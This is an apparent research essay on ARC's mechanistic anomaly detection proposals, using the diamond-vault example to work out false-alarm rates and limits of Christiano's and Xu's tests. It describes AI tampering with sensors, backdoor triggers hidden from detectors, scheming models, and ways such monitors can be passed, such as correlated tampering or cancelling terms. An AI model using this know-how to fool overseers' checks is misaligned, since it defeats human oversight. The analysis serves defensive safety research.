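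This also catches most triggers if the attacker has changed the output on less than one input in ten billion, which is the square of the cutoff. The original and altered trees disagree on every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both trees, so the total probability of these inputs must be below one in ten billion. That probability is at least the product of the two leaves' probabilities. The original leaf is usually more common than the cutoff of one in 100,000, so the altered leaf must be rarer than the cutoff. The rarity of the harmful case therefore follows from the limits on the attacker in this setting, whereas the vault's owner has to assume it.

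Christiano described the false alarms in the billion-factor example as "quantitatively mild" and manageable. The bound supports this if *N*ε is small, and the first of Christiano's two remedies is to make ε smaller. In the example, halving ε to half a billionth removes every false alarm, because no type of object permanence is then rare enough to leave out.

Such a small ε is hard to justify. If people check *n* random samples and find no tampering, the owner can rule out, with 95% confidence, tampering that makes up more than about 3/*n* of the data. A tolerance of half a billionth would therefore need about six billion checked samples, and the people checking them would have to be able to recognise tampering. If the owner sets ε to 3/*n*, the bound on false alarms becomes 3*N*/*n*, which is small only if there are many more samples than mechanisms. Fewer samples could be enough if the owner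 had other evidence, for example that nobody was capable of tampering when the data was collected.

Equally common mechanisms are also a special case. Suppose a million mechanisms have shares that fall off roughly as word frequencies do, with the second most common half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. A tolerance of one in a million then flags 18.5% of trusted inputs, and a tolerance of one in ten million flags 2.5%. Whether 18.5% is mild depends on what the detector is for. An owner choosing between plans can discard the flagged ones and may still have plenty left. An operator who has to stop the system and investigate each flag would find the detector close to useless. With a billion equal factors, even the owner would have no plans left to choose from.

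Christiano's second remedy is to ask the AI for a distribution of plans in which the reasons the diamond appears safe occur about as often as they normally do. The text gives no details, but one could make this precise by testing the whole distribution at once. If the plans have exactly the normal mix of reasons, excluding reasons with a combined trusted share of at most ε also excludes at most ε of the plans. Every sufficient sub-explanation then covers at least 1 − ε of the plans, even with a billion equal factors. But if a tenth of the plans worked by tampering, the sub-explanation without tampering would cover at most 90% of them, and the distribution would fail the test.

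A distribution that passes therefore contains at most a fraction ε of plans that involve tampering. This protects an owner who draws one plan at random. If the owner draws a million plans and takes the one with the most convincing forecast, the chance of choosing one that involves tampering could be as high as a million times ε. If ε is one in a billion, that chance is one in a thousand. The remedy becomes less effective as the owner compares more plans.

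### Approving every mechanism seen in training

Xu's alternative does not need a tolerance. It approves every mechanism active on at least one of *n* trusted samples and flags all others. Xu told Filan that the false alarm rate would be of order 1/*n*, so collecting more samples would lower it. This assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the samples.

The estimate fails when many mechanisms are rare, as the earlier example of a million equally common mechanisms showed. To calculate the rate in general, we need the missing mass, which is the combined share of the mechanisms that don't appear in the sample. A mechanism with share *s* is absent from all *n* samples with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ, in which case it adds *s* to the missing mass. The expected missing mass is therefore the sum of *s*ₖ(1 − *s*ₖ)ⁿ over all the mechanisms. If all the mechanisms are harmless, this is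 also the expected rate of false alarms.

Each term is largest when the mechanism's share is 1/(*n* + 1), and is then slightly less than 1/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. A much more common mechanism would almost certainly have appeared in the samples, and a much rarer one contributes little even if it is missing. One mechanism can cause false alarms at a rate of at most about 0.37/*n*, as Xu expected, but *N* mechanisms together can cause them at a rate of up to about 0.37*N*/*n*.

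*The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) proves this bound for samples of any kind, such as fish from a pond or words from a text. It also gives a more useful bound, *e*^(−*n*/*N*), for when *n* is no larger than *N*, and shows that both bounds are essentially tight. Neither this paper nor Xu applies the result to a model's mechanisms, but the mathematics carries over if the mechanisms are disjoint and someone can tell which one is active on each input.

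The same formula gives the earlier figure of 37% for a million equally common mechanisms and a million samples, since (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37. The next table compares Xu's method after a million samples with Christiano's test at a tolerance of one in a million. It gives the percentage of ordinary inputs that each method would be expected to flag when all the mechanisms are harmless.

| Mechanisms behind the behaviour | Christiano's test, ε = 1 in a million | Xu's approval, a million samples |
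|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally common | 0% | Almost 0% |
| One very common, plus 999 with a share of one in a million each | 0.1% | 0.037% |
| A million, with shares falling off like word frequencies | 18.5% | 15% |
| A million equally common | 100% | 37% |

The second row is close to the worst case for approval with a thousand mechanisms. Berend and Kontorovich prove that when there are clearly more samples than types, the expected missing mass is largest if one type is common and all the others are equally rare, each with a share of about 1/*n*. A model that does one thing nearly all the time and has many special cases could plausibly have this distribution. Reducing the worst-case rate for a thousand mechanisms to one in a million would take about 370 million samples.

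If the number of mechanisms is unlimited, the expected missing mass still always falls towards zero as the sample grows, but no general rate of decline can be guaranteed. Berend and Kontorovich show that for any rate, however slow, there is a distribution whose expected missing mass falls more slowly.

In practice, people would not know the number of mechanisms or their shares. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) points out that the missing mass cannot be observed directly in the data, because it also depends on the true distribution. But the Good–Turing estimator gives a simple estimate, which is the number of items that appear exactly once in the sample divided by the sample size, *n*. If 20,000 mechanisms are each active on exactly one of a million samples, then about 2% of new inputs will probably use a mechanism that is not on the approved list. On average,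 the estimate is too high by at most 1/*n*.

The true missing mass can also differ from its expected value. Berend and Kontorovich cite a bound under which the chance that it differs by 0.3 percentage points or more after a million samples is below 0.03%. This bound is precise enough if the expected value is 37%, but it can't show that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million. Showing that would require knowing how many samples are needed to keep the missing mass below a given level with a given probability. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* studies this question.

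Xu's plan to inspect flagged mechanisms and approve the harmless ones reduces false alarms over time. With a million equally common mechanisms, the rate falls from 37% to about 14% after a second million inputs, and to 0.7% after five million in total. But people would have to inspect about 230,000 new mechanisms during the second million inputs.

A larger problem is that approval can let tampering through. If tampering accounts for 0.0001 of samples, as in the first version of the vault example, it has about a 10% chance of appearing among a thousand samples and would appear about a hundred times among a million. If it appears and nobody recognises it, it goes on the approved list, whereas Christiano's test with ε = 0.0005 would still flag it. More samples therefore mean fewer false alarms but a greater chance of approving something harmful. Xu avoids this by assuming a set of samples on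 which the AI never does anything bad.

### What can count as a sub-explanation

According to ARC's text, Christiano's test depends crucially on a fixed list of reasons, each of which a sub-explanation either keeps or drops as a whole. Forming a sub-explanation should be like picking terms out of a sum, not like training a classifier that can label any case as good or bad.

If a sub-explanation could leave out any set of inputs, one could always take the full explanation, drop only the new input, and still explain the trusted data almost as well. The test would then flag everything, including the undisturbed diamond, as it did with the arbitrary event *X* in the game of life. The same happens with the billion types of object permanence, except that here each input counts as a separate reason.

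Christiano describes this danger the other way round, writing that with such a free choice one could always find "a plausibly-good reason that explains any given instance". This would ruin a test that passes an input if at least one sufficient sub-explanation accounts for it, because one could add the thief's input to the accepted cases without penalty, and every input would pass.

But the proposed test takes the smallest amount that any sufficient sub-explanation explains, so finding one that explains the thief's input does not help that input pass. Such a sub-explanation usually exists anyway, because the full explanation is always sufficient and covers tampering whenever tampering is on the list. The sentence fits the proposed test only if "explains" is read as "fails to explain". The conclusion is the same on either reading, because a free choice of inputs makes the test useless, whether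 it flags everything or passes everything.

Christiano and colleagues prove a similar result about backdoors. The attacker must choose the altered function from some class of functions, and the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Even with unlimited computing time, the defender can win reliably only if the fraction of inputs the attacker may change is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension.

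Suppose the class can produce every pattern of outputs on a million equally likely inputs, and the attacker may change the output on one input in a million. The attacker then changes only the output on the trigger. The altered function is also in the class and could just as well have been the original, so the defender can only guess whether the function was altered.

A fixed list of terms does not solve the problem if the list hides the rare case. Christiano and colleagues give an example that Thomas Read found, in which a function of 20 random bits outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The attacker's version also outputs 1 when the first 19 bits are all 1 and the last bit is 0, so it differs from the original on about one input in a million.

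One way to write the altered function is "the first 19 bits are all 1, or the last two bits are both 1". The first condition holds for only one random input in 524,288, so a detector that looks for rare cases would flag it. But Read found an equivalent formula that adds the conditions one at a time, in a long chain of steps that each combine two values with "and" or "or". On random inputs, every possible pair of values reaches every step at least an eighth of the time, so a detector that checks each step for unusual values finds nothing rare on the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence could first rewrite the formula, but they do not have a general method for doing so.

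## Applying an explanation of an average to a single input

The calculations with shares all depend on being able to tell which mechanism is at work on a new input. An explanation of why the predictor usually forecasts a diamond does not automatically show this, because it accounts for how often the predictor makes that forecast across many inputs rather than why it does so on a particular one.

Philosophers make a similar distinction between type-level causes, which produce an effect in general, and token-level causes, which produced it on one occasion. *Why am I stuck?* (Dash, Voortman and de Jongh) illustrates this with lung cancer. Smoking, asbestos and genes all cause the disease in general, but Bob's case may be due only to the time he inhaled asbestos, even if he also smoked. The paper also describes how merging mechanisms can lose information. Brushing your teeth too hard irritates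 your gums, but brushing also kills bacteria, which relieves irritation. A table that gives only the overall probability of irritation after brushing combines the two effects, so you can't tell from it which one occurred this morning.

### Estimates based on an argument

ARC proposes using the heuristic estimator, the program that turns arguments into a number, to apply an explanation of an average to a single input. G(*Y* | π) is the estimator's estimate of a quantity *Y* when π is the only argument it receives.

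The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on these estimators gives an example. Let *Y* be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the twenty numbers from 101 to 120. With no argument, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. If π contains a calculation showing that the digit for √101 is 5, the estimate rises to 90.5. If π also shows that the digit for √102 is 4, the estimate returns to 90. The estimator uses only the calculations in π, even though a calculator could find the exact sum.

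The same text turns this into a method for detecting anomalies, which formalizes the test Neyman proposed. Let *L*(*x*) be the model's loss on input *x*, a number that is low when the model does well.

1. Find an argument π for which G(E[*L*] | π), the estimated average loss on the trusted data *D*, is low.
2. Take a new input *x*\* on which the model's loss is also low, and calculate G(*L*(*x*\*) | π) with the same π.
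3. If this estimate is high, flag the input.

It is hard to decide what information about *x*\* the estimator may use. If it has only π, it cannot distinguish *x*\* from any other input, so it can only return the low average and will never flag anything. If it can use every number the model computes on *x*\*, it can calculate the true loss, which is also low, so it will still never flag anything. The explanation therefore has to determine which of these numbers the estimator may use.

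ARC wants its estimates to be linear, meaning that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates. The estimated average loss on *D* then equals the average of the estimated losses on the individual inputs. If that average is 0.01 and no individual estimate is negative, at most 1% of trusted inputs can have an estimated loss of 1 or more. A good explanation would therefore cause few false alarms, however many mechanisms it contained.

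This doesn't protect against a harmful mechanism that π includes. With a single fixed π, the recipe is close to the any-case test. Christiano's stricter test would require repeating the second step for every part of π that keeps the estimated average loss nearly as low.

Nobody has an estimator that can do all this for a large network. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) argue that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, since it could correct any error it predicted. They tried several ways to make this precise but did not settle which one is right.

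### Mean and covariance propagation

Christiano and colleagues had already described some simple estimators in their 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. These estimators work through a calculation made up of additions and multiplications, one step at a time.

Mean propagation keeps an estimated mean for each intermediate result. It adds the means for a sum, which introduces no new error, and multiplies them for a product, which is correct only if the two factors are uncorrelated. For example, if *z* has mean 0 and variance 1, mean propagation estimates the mean of *z*² as 0, but the correct value is 1.

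Covariance propagation also keeps the variances and covariances. If *a* and *b* have means μₐ and μ_b and covariance σ, it estimates the average of *ab* as μₐμ_b + σ, which is exact if those three numbers are exact. To estimate the covariance of *ab* with a third quantity, it needs a further assumption, so it treats *a*, *b* and that quantity as jointly Gaussian.

Keeping every covariance in a calculation with *n* steps takes about *n*² operations. A faster version tracks only selected pairs and sets the other covariances to zero. The list of tracked pairs is the argument π. Suppose *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the calculation is (*z*₁ + *z*₂)(1 + *z*₂). Mean propagation estimates its mean as 0 × 1 = 0. If π includes the pair of factors, which both contain *z*₂, the estimate becomes 1, which is correct.

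Leaving out covariances can also produce impossible estimates. Suppose *X*, *Y* and *Z* have mean 0 and variance 1, and *Y* has a covariance of 0.9 with each of the others. If π does not track *X* and *Z* as a pair, the estimated average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² is −1.2, although a square can't be negative. This undermines the bound on false alarms, because an estimated average loss of 0.01 could combine large positive estimates on many trusted inputs with negative estimates on others.

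Even so, ARC chose covariance propagation as its test case in 2022. It hoped to split an effect into parts and then measure how well some of those parts explain a single instance.

### Two explanations of the same behaviour

Suppose a model multiplies two numbers, *a* and *b*. On trusted data, (*a*, *b*) is (1, 1) half the time and (−1, −1) the other half, so the output is always 1. For simplicity, we estimate the output itself and treat 1 as the good result.

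One explanation has two cases, each with a share of 50%. Both numbers are 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so the product is 1 in either case.

The other explanation has no cases and consists of one tracked pair. Both numbers average 0 and their covariance is 1, so the estimated average output is 0 × 0 + 1 = 1. Without that pair, the estimate is 0.

The covariance belongs to the whole distribution, whereas a single input supplies only two numbers. To apply the explanation to one input, we have to rewrite the product so that the covariance has a counterpart there. Let Δ*a* = *a* − μₐ and Δ*b* = *b* − μ_b be the distances from the two means. Multiplying out gives

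*ab* = μₐμ_b + μ_bΔ*a* + μₐΔ*b* + Δ*a*Δ*b*.

The average of the last term is the covariance σ. If we move this average to the front, we get

*ab* = (μₐμ_b + σ) + μ_bΔ*a* + μₐΔ*b* + (Δ*a*Δ*b* − σ).

The first bracket is the mean of the product. The next two terms are linear, and each multiplies one number's deviation by the other number's mean. For example, if *a* averages 2 and *b* averages 5, raising *a* by 1 adds 5 to the product. The last bracket is the interaction term, which averages zero on trusted data.

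A natural rule is to keep both σ and the interaction term if π tracks the pair, and otherwise to drop both. (The 2022 paper defines the method only for averages, so this rule is an extension of it.)

In our example both means are 0, so the linear terms are 0. On the input (1, 1), the output is 1, but the estimate without the tracked pair is 0. With the tracked pair, the estimate is 1 + 0 + 0 + (1 − 1) = 1. The input (−1, −1) gives the same results.

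The number of mechanisms here depends partly on the explanation. The model does the same multiplication throughout, and we can describe its success as two cases or as one correlation. The choice matters a lot in practice when there are many pairs. Suppose the model multiplies thirty such pairs together, and the sign of each pair is an independent coin toss. An explanation by cases then has 2³⁰ cases (about 1.07 billion), each with a share of just under one in a billion. At a tolerance of one in a billion, Christiano's test allows any single case to be left out, so it flags every trusted input.

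The other explanation has only thirty tracked pairs. Leaving out any one of them reduces the estimated average output from 1 to 0, so the test must keep them all, and it flags no trusted inputs. ARC's example with a billion types of object permanence may therefore be less worrying than it seems, if the types have a common structure that a better explanation could use. This doesn't show that cases can always be merged in this way.

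### What the merged explanation lets through

The input (3, 1/3) also has output 1. Neither of the two cases covers it, so the explanation by cases flags it. With the tracked pair, the interaction term is 3 × 1/3 − 1 = 0 and the estimate is 1, so the input passes.

The same is true of (1000, 0.001) and any other pair whose product is 1. Once π tracks the pair, the four terms always add up to exactly *ab*, so the estimator has only redone the multiplication. Dropping the interaction term and keeping σ doesn't help either, because the estimate is then 1 for every input.

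It isn't obvious whether (3, 1/3) should pass. It may be harmless if *a* and *b* are measurements that naturally vary in opposite directions. But it resembles the robber's perfect replica, because one number has tripled and the other has shrunk by exactly enough to hide the change.

An explanation without cases doesn't have to be so permissive. We could explain the output by noting that *b* always equals *a* and that *a*² is always 1. This also covers all the trusted data at once, but it does not apply to (3, 1/3). The covariance explanation applies to more inputs because the covariance contains so little information. When two numbers each average zero, their covariance is the average of their product, which is what we wanted to explain.

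A better explanation would include where the covariance comes from. Suppose the model computes *a* = *s* + *p* and *b* = *s* + *q*, where *s* is 1 or −1 on trusted data and *p* and *q* are always 0. The product is then *s*² + *sq* + *ps* + *pq*. Only the first term matters on trusted data, so an explanation can track *s* and ignore the other three terms. There are now several ways for the model to arrive at (3, 1/3):

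- If *s* = 0, *p* = 3 and *q* = 1/3, the estimate is *s*² = 0. The actual output is 1, so the recipe flags the input.
- If *s* = 1, *p* = 2 and *q* = −2/3, the estimate is 1 and the input passes. The three terms outside the explanation are −2/3, 2 and −4/3, which add up to zero.

The flag now depends on how the model computed the two numbers, as it should in a mechanistic test. But the input with *s* = 1 passes only because three unfamiliar contributions happen to cancel. The recipe compares totals, so it can miss a new mechanism that leaves the total unchanged.

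### Preferring short explanations

If the number of cases depends on the explanation, we need a reason to prefer one explanation to another. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* suggests measuring how surprising the behaviour is once we have the explanation, then adding how surprising the explanation itself is. It measures both in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads.

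Its worked example is a circuit that takes eight true-or-false values as input. The circuit looks fairly random, but it outputs true for all 256 possible inputs.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true three times in four on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
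| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always true. A list of all 256 cases would also leave nothing unexplained, but it wouldn't reduce the total surprise, because each line would be as surprising as the output it covers. Christiano and colleagues made the same point in 2022 about proofs that check every case, which replace one unexplained fact with a long series of coincidences.

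For the thirty pairs, this strongly favours merging. Listing the cases takes about a billion bits, while identifying all thirty tracked pairs takes roughly 320. There are 1,770 ways to choose two of the sixty numbers, so each pair takes about 11 bits. With only one pair, there are two trusted inputs to list, and the difference is too small to decide whether to merge.

A preference for short explanations doesn't always favour merging. ARC considers a network that has memorised separate facts, and concludes that a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. A model that has memorised a million unrelated facts may therefore have a million mechanisms.

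Shorter explanations can also make the test stricter, because they leave out connections that aren't needed to estimate the average. Suppose the output is *ab* + *cd*, where *a* and *b* are as before, *c* is 1 or −1 at random, and *d* is always 0 on trusted data. Tracking *c* and *d* as a pair adds length without improving the estimated average, so the shortest explanation leaves the pair out. On the new input *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1, *d* = 2, the output is −1 + 2 = 1, which looks normal. The short explanation gives an estimate of −1, and the recipe flags the input. If π had also tracked the pair, the estimate would have been 1 and the input would have passed.

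Whether the shortest explanation includes a rare mechanism depends on how many inputs we count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tampering occurs in 0.01% of trusted inputs, that describing it takes 500 bits, and that each unexplained instance adds 10 bits to the total length. Among 10,000 trusted inputs we would expect one instance, so describing tampering would save only 10 bits and the shortest explanation would omit it. Among a million we would expect a hundred instances, so the description would save 1,000 bits and the shortest explanation would include it.

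This may be why simple explanations did not reliably leave out oddities, as ARC had earlier hoped they would. The circuit has only 256 inputs, so ARC could count them all, but for a large model someone has to decide how many inputs to count. The calculation also treats the guard's harmless accident the same way as tampering, so shortness alone can't distinguish them.

### Estimating averages without sampling

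The Alignment Research Center's more recent work has concentrated on the first step of the recipe, estimating an average from the structure of a model. *Competing with sampling*, which describes the center's progress in 2025, sets out a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. For any type of model, there should be an estimator that does at least as well as random sampling, provided it receives a suitable explanation π that is not much longer than the model's own list of parameters. In the time it takes to run the model *k* times, the estimator's squared error should be no larger than that expected from averaging *k* random outputs.

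The estimator must also be mechanistic, which here means it must not assume that unseen inputs resemble those it has checked. Suppose a model takes *n* bits as input, its average output is 0 according to π, and the estimator checks a hundred inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because π provides no reason for the other inputs to behave the same way.

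The first version of the principle had a loophole because π could contain the answer. ARC therefore divides the input into a context *c* and a remainder *x*. The estimator must estimate the average output over *x* for a randomly chosen *c*, and the limit on its error applies only on average over contexts.

This could help with Christiano's test, because a mechanism's share is an average over trusted data. In one of ARC's examples, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the probability of a catastrophe as 10⁻¹⁸ from about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Such estimates could justify a much smaller tolerance than checking samples can, if someone can specify what counts as tampering.

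But the principle does not let us judge a single input. To apply it to *x*\*, we could put the whole input into the context, leaving nothing random. Sampling then means running the model once, which gives the exact output, and the estimator can match this by also running the model. This reproduces the output we already had but does not explain why the model produced it.

We could instead put only part of the input into the context, for example by fixing the plan for guarding the diamond and varying everything else. The estimate would then be about a family of similar situations. But an estimate with an average squared error of 0.0001 could still be off by 1 on one context in ten thousand. ARC limits its claim to questions that nobody has selected adversarially, and the estimate may fail on a plan that involves tampering.

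The results so far also concern averages. By the end of 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a method that competes with sampling for estimating the chance that a random direction lies on the positive side of several random planes. It also had a competitive method for simple layered networks with random weights. This second method extends covariance propagation to relationships among three or more quantities. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes it as one of ARC's main achievements, and ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on it.

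Trained networks are harder, and ARC had made only partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. In such a network, the largest contributions may come from relationships among many quantities at once, which a method that tracks only pairs and triples could miss.

ARC has also proposed a way to estimate how likely the model's output on a single input, *x*\*, is to be catastrophic. The estimator would combine π with the model's computation on *x*\*, and would need a separate program that recognises catastrophic outputs. This would be useful if that program were too slow to run every time. But the estimator would detect only what the program can recognise, and the program might also miss tampering that fools people.

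In Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), the main use of explanations is to predict when a model will stop performing well on a new distribution of inputs. Christiano still expects them to help define what a model should aim for in terms of what causes its good results, which is what the vault example is meant to show. But Christiano thinks the main obstacle is finding explanations at all, and that this is less than 50% likely to be tractable.

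## Allowing new harmless actions while still catching sensor tampering

Christiano's test compares a new input with the mechanisms at work in the trusted data. That is a handicap if the AI has to protect the diamond in a way that nobody has used before. Christiano considered this a more severe problem than false alarms on ordinary inputs, and ARC's 2022 text illustrates it with three ways in which the diamond can appear safe:

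- Nobody tries to steal it.
- Someone tries to steal it, and a clever defence stops them.
- Someone steals it and tampers with the sensors, which go on showing a diamond.

If the trusted data contains no attempted thefts, the quiet days account for practically all the behaviour. The clever defence has a share of zero, so the test flags it along with the tampering, however small ε is.

The owner could add some robberies to the trusted data. If a locked door stops a robber on 5% of trusted inputs, that defence passes at any tolerance below 5%. But this helps only with defences in the data, and a robber with new equipment may require a new defence.

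Christiano still saw uses for a detector with this fault. A model that sticks to familiar mechanisms can still be superhuman and may find plans that no person could understand, as long as the diamond ends up on camera in the familiar way. If the worry is a scheming model, flagging every unfamiliar situation for people to investigate may also be acceptable. This is not enough in the vault, because people may be unable to tell whether a flagged plan protects the diamond or only its image on camera.

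### The normal reason and any reason

In the interview with Filan, Xu gave the example of a meteor heading for Earth. People would want an AI to do something unprecedented to deflect it, but not to start a rebellion while everyone was distracted. Both actions would be new, so newness alone can't distinguish them.

Xu first suggested narrowing what the detector examines. Suppose the AI has a policy, which chooses an action, and a predictor, which forecasts what the cameras will show afterwards. A separate classifier decides whether the forecast shows a diamond. If the detector ignores the policy, it won't flag unusual planning. Filan's test case was a devil who will take the diamond unless the AI wins a game of chess. A detector that ignores the policy would not flag the AI for thinking about chess, even though it had never done so before.

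Filan replied that someone would then have to find these parts inside a trained network, or build the network in separate parts from the start. Xu did not find the suggestion particularly plausible either. It also leaves part of the problem unsolved, because winning at chess and building a wall are different ways of keeping a diamond, and they differ in the predictor's forecast as well as in the planning.

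Xu's other idea was to divide the causal history at the diamond and require only that the diamond appear on camera for the normal reason. The diamond itself can be there for any reason, including that the AI used a wall, a chess game or a military campaign to keep it in place.

With a single sensor, there is no obvious place to divide the chain of causes. It runs from "nobody steals the diamond" through "the diamond is safe" to "the camera shows a diamond", and nothing marks the middle step as the one the owner cares about. Christiano therefore adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond, so that the owner can trace both readings back to their nearest common cause. That cause is "the diamond is safe" after a quiet day or a successful defence, but not after tampering, because the robber has manipulated the camera and the plate separately.

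### The two-sensor test

In the test built on this idea, the explanation now has to account for why both sensors so often show a diamond at the same time.

1. Take every sub-explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases in which both sensors are on.
2. Keep only those that also account for the camera's reading and the plate's reading, each on its own, on the new input.
3. Among these, find the one that accounts for the least of the fact that both sensors are on. If it accounts for none of it, flag the input.

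A sub-explanation can account for each sensor reading without accounting for both together, though Xu admitted to Filan that this sounds absurd. It is possible because a heuristic argument contains only the connections that someone has pointed out. The argument can treat "both sensors are on" as a separate quantity, with its own contributions that a sub-explanation may keep or drop.

A little algebra makes this concrete. Let *D* be 1 if the diamond is in place and 0 if it is not. Let *T*₁ be 1 if something other than the diamond turns the camera's reading on, and let *T*₂ be the same for the plate. As long as the diamond and a false signal do not coincide, the two readings are *D* + *T*₁ and *D* + *T*₂. Both are on when their product is 1, and the product is

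*D*·*D* + *D*·*T*₂ + *T*₁·*D* + *T*₁·*T*₂.

In Xu's example, the diamond is present on half the trusted inputs. Suppose that when it is absent, noise turns each sensor on independently with probability 0.001. Each sensor is then on about half the time, nearly always together with the other. The term *D*·*D* averages 0.5 and the two mixed terms average zero. The last term averages 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.0000005, so noise accounts for about a millionth of the cases in which both sensors are on.

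Suppose a robber comes for the first time and the AI builds a wall, so *D* is 1 and there are no false signals. Only the diamond can account for the camera's reading, so step 2 forces every sub-explanation to include the wall's effect on the diamond, although no trusted input contains a wall. Step 1 forces every sub-explanation to include *D*·*D*, because that term accounts for almost all the trusted cases. The wall's effect and *D*·*D* together explain why both sensors are on, so the input passes.

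If the AI tampers with both sensors instead, *D* is 0 and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are both 1. Step 2 requires the sub-explanation to include the effect of the tampering on each sensor. But the sub-explanation can leave out *T*₁·*T*₂ and still explain all but a millionth of the trusted behaviour. The three remaining terms are all zero, so the sub-explanation accounts for each reading but not for the pair, and the test flags the input.

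ARC describes the same choice in terms of variances and covariances. The sub-explanation keeps the link through which changes in the diamond's safety make the two readings change together. It also keeps the links from tampering to each reading, but drops the link from tampering to their covariance. Christiano thought this looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation such as cumulant propagation, which extends covariance propagation to relationships among three or more quantities. But ARC had mostly put the idea aside until it better understood how explanations and attributions would work in general.

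The second sensor also allows a much smaller tolerance. Noise accounts for about 0.1% of the times the camera alone is on, so a test using only the camera would need a tolerance ε of about 0.001 to exclude noise. With both sensors, an ε of one in a million is enough, and a third independent sensor would lower it to about one in a billion.

Those figures depend on the noise being independent. Suppose a power surge turns on both sensors in 1% of the trusted cases where the diamond is absent. Surges then account for about 1% of the cases where both sensors are on. At Xu's tolerance of 0.001, every sub-explanation has to include surges, so a thief who causes one passes the test.

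Rare harmless mechanisms can also cause false alarms if they lie between the diamond and the sensors. Suppose the camera works in a thousand equally common kinds of lighting, and the explanation lists each as a separate case. Each case has a share of 0.001, so at the same tolerance a sub-explanation can drop whichever one applies to a given input. The test then flags every input because of the lighting, even though it allows the AI to build a new kind of wall.

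A fake diamond of the right weight raises another difficulty, because a single object then causes both readings. In the trusted data, something that looks and weighs like a diamond is on the plate exactly when the diamond is there, so the readings do not determine which of these two conditions is their common cause. The test catches the fake only if the predictor's computation distinguishes it from the diamond and the explanation uses that distinction. More sensors could help, such as one that measures hardness, and Christiano notes that the real world has far more relationships of this kind than a camera and a plate provide.

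### Five levers

Xu gave Filan a small example to try the test on. A robber is coming, which never happened in training, and the predictor receives the positions of five levers, all initially off. Turning on levers 1, 2 and 3 together builds a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 turns on the first sensor, and lever 5 turns on the second. Each lever costs a dollar to move.

An AI that searches for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors will choose levers 4 and 5, which together cost two dollars, over the wall, which costs three. The two-sensor test rejects the levers because a sub-explanation can include each lever's effect on its own sensor and leave out the combination. It accepts the wall because only the diamond accounts for either reading.

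Of the 32 possible lever settings, 11 turn on both sensors. Seven of these leave the wall unbuilt and rely on the tampering levers, 4 and 5. The other four build the wall, with or without moving those levers. Xu remarked that it doesn't really matter if the AI does both, since the diamond is safe anyway. But the test as stated flags a plan that does both. Levers 4 and 5 are enough to account for the two readings, so a sub-explanation can ignore the wall and then also drop the combined effect of the two levers.

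If the AI builds the wall and moves only lever 4, the plan passes. The second sensor then depends on the diamond, so the sub-explanation has to include the wall, and once it does, the diamond accounts for both sensors. The test therefore accepts three of the 11 settings. All three protect the diamond, and the one harmless plan it rejects costs two dollars more than the wall alone.

### A single plan behind both readings

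Filan's objection that the AI's wish for a diamond could explain both false readings applies to this test. Xu answers that the explanation must also cover how the action affected each sensor, which gives it parts that a sub-explanation can separate.

Suppose a sixth lever plays a recording into both sensors at once. The explanation can contain three items: the recording's effect on the first sensor, its effect on the second, and its contribution to their agreement. Recordings produced almost none of the agreement in the trusted data, so a sub-explanation can drop that contribution and keep the other two items. The test therefore flags the recording, even though it is a single cause of both readings. The test would fail only if the explanation treated "the AI gets what it wants" as one indivisible item. Step 2 would then require every sub-explanation to include the whole item, which would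 account for both readings.

The wish also doesn't explain why the sensors agree on trusted data. It never changes, like the desire for paperclips in ARC's example of a schemer, but the sensors are on together only half the time in that data.

Xu was less confident than this suggests and called the area confusing. Xu found the argument "The AI wanted it, so it happened" compelling in some sense. The problem is simpler if the model only forecasts what the sensors will show and takes no actions. Filan pointed out that this assumes the predictor is trying to predict and not to fool anyone. Xu agreed that the simplest setting assumes a benign predictor, and that this assumption is unrealistic in a variety of cases.

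### Better sensors

An AI that makes people's lives better will probably also make their sensors better. Filan imagined two people who watch camera feeds and report whether humanity is flourishing. The AI might keep them healthy, help them concentrate or help them talk to each other. These actions are harmless, but they could change how the two people's reports relate to what is happening and to each other.

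The two-sensor test runs into difficulty when the watchers talk to each other. Suppose each watcher wrongly reports that all is well one time in a thousand, as the sensors did in the earlier calculation. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in about a millionth of the cases where both report that all is well. If the second watcher starts to rely on the first one's opinion, they will share most errors, and that figure will rise towards one in a thousand. An owner who keeps using a tolerance of one in a million, with new trusted data from the two watchers, would then have to accept shared errors as part of the normal explanation.

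Xu's fallback was to have people design every sensor improvement themselves, while the AI protected the sensors from meteors and hostile AIs. People could still ask the AI for things they could point to using the trusted data, such as some iron or a strawberry to eat, as long as those things appeared for the normal reason. Xu doubted that people could ask for a better camera in this way.

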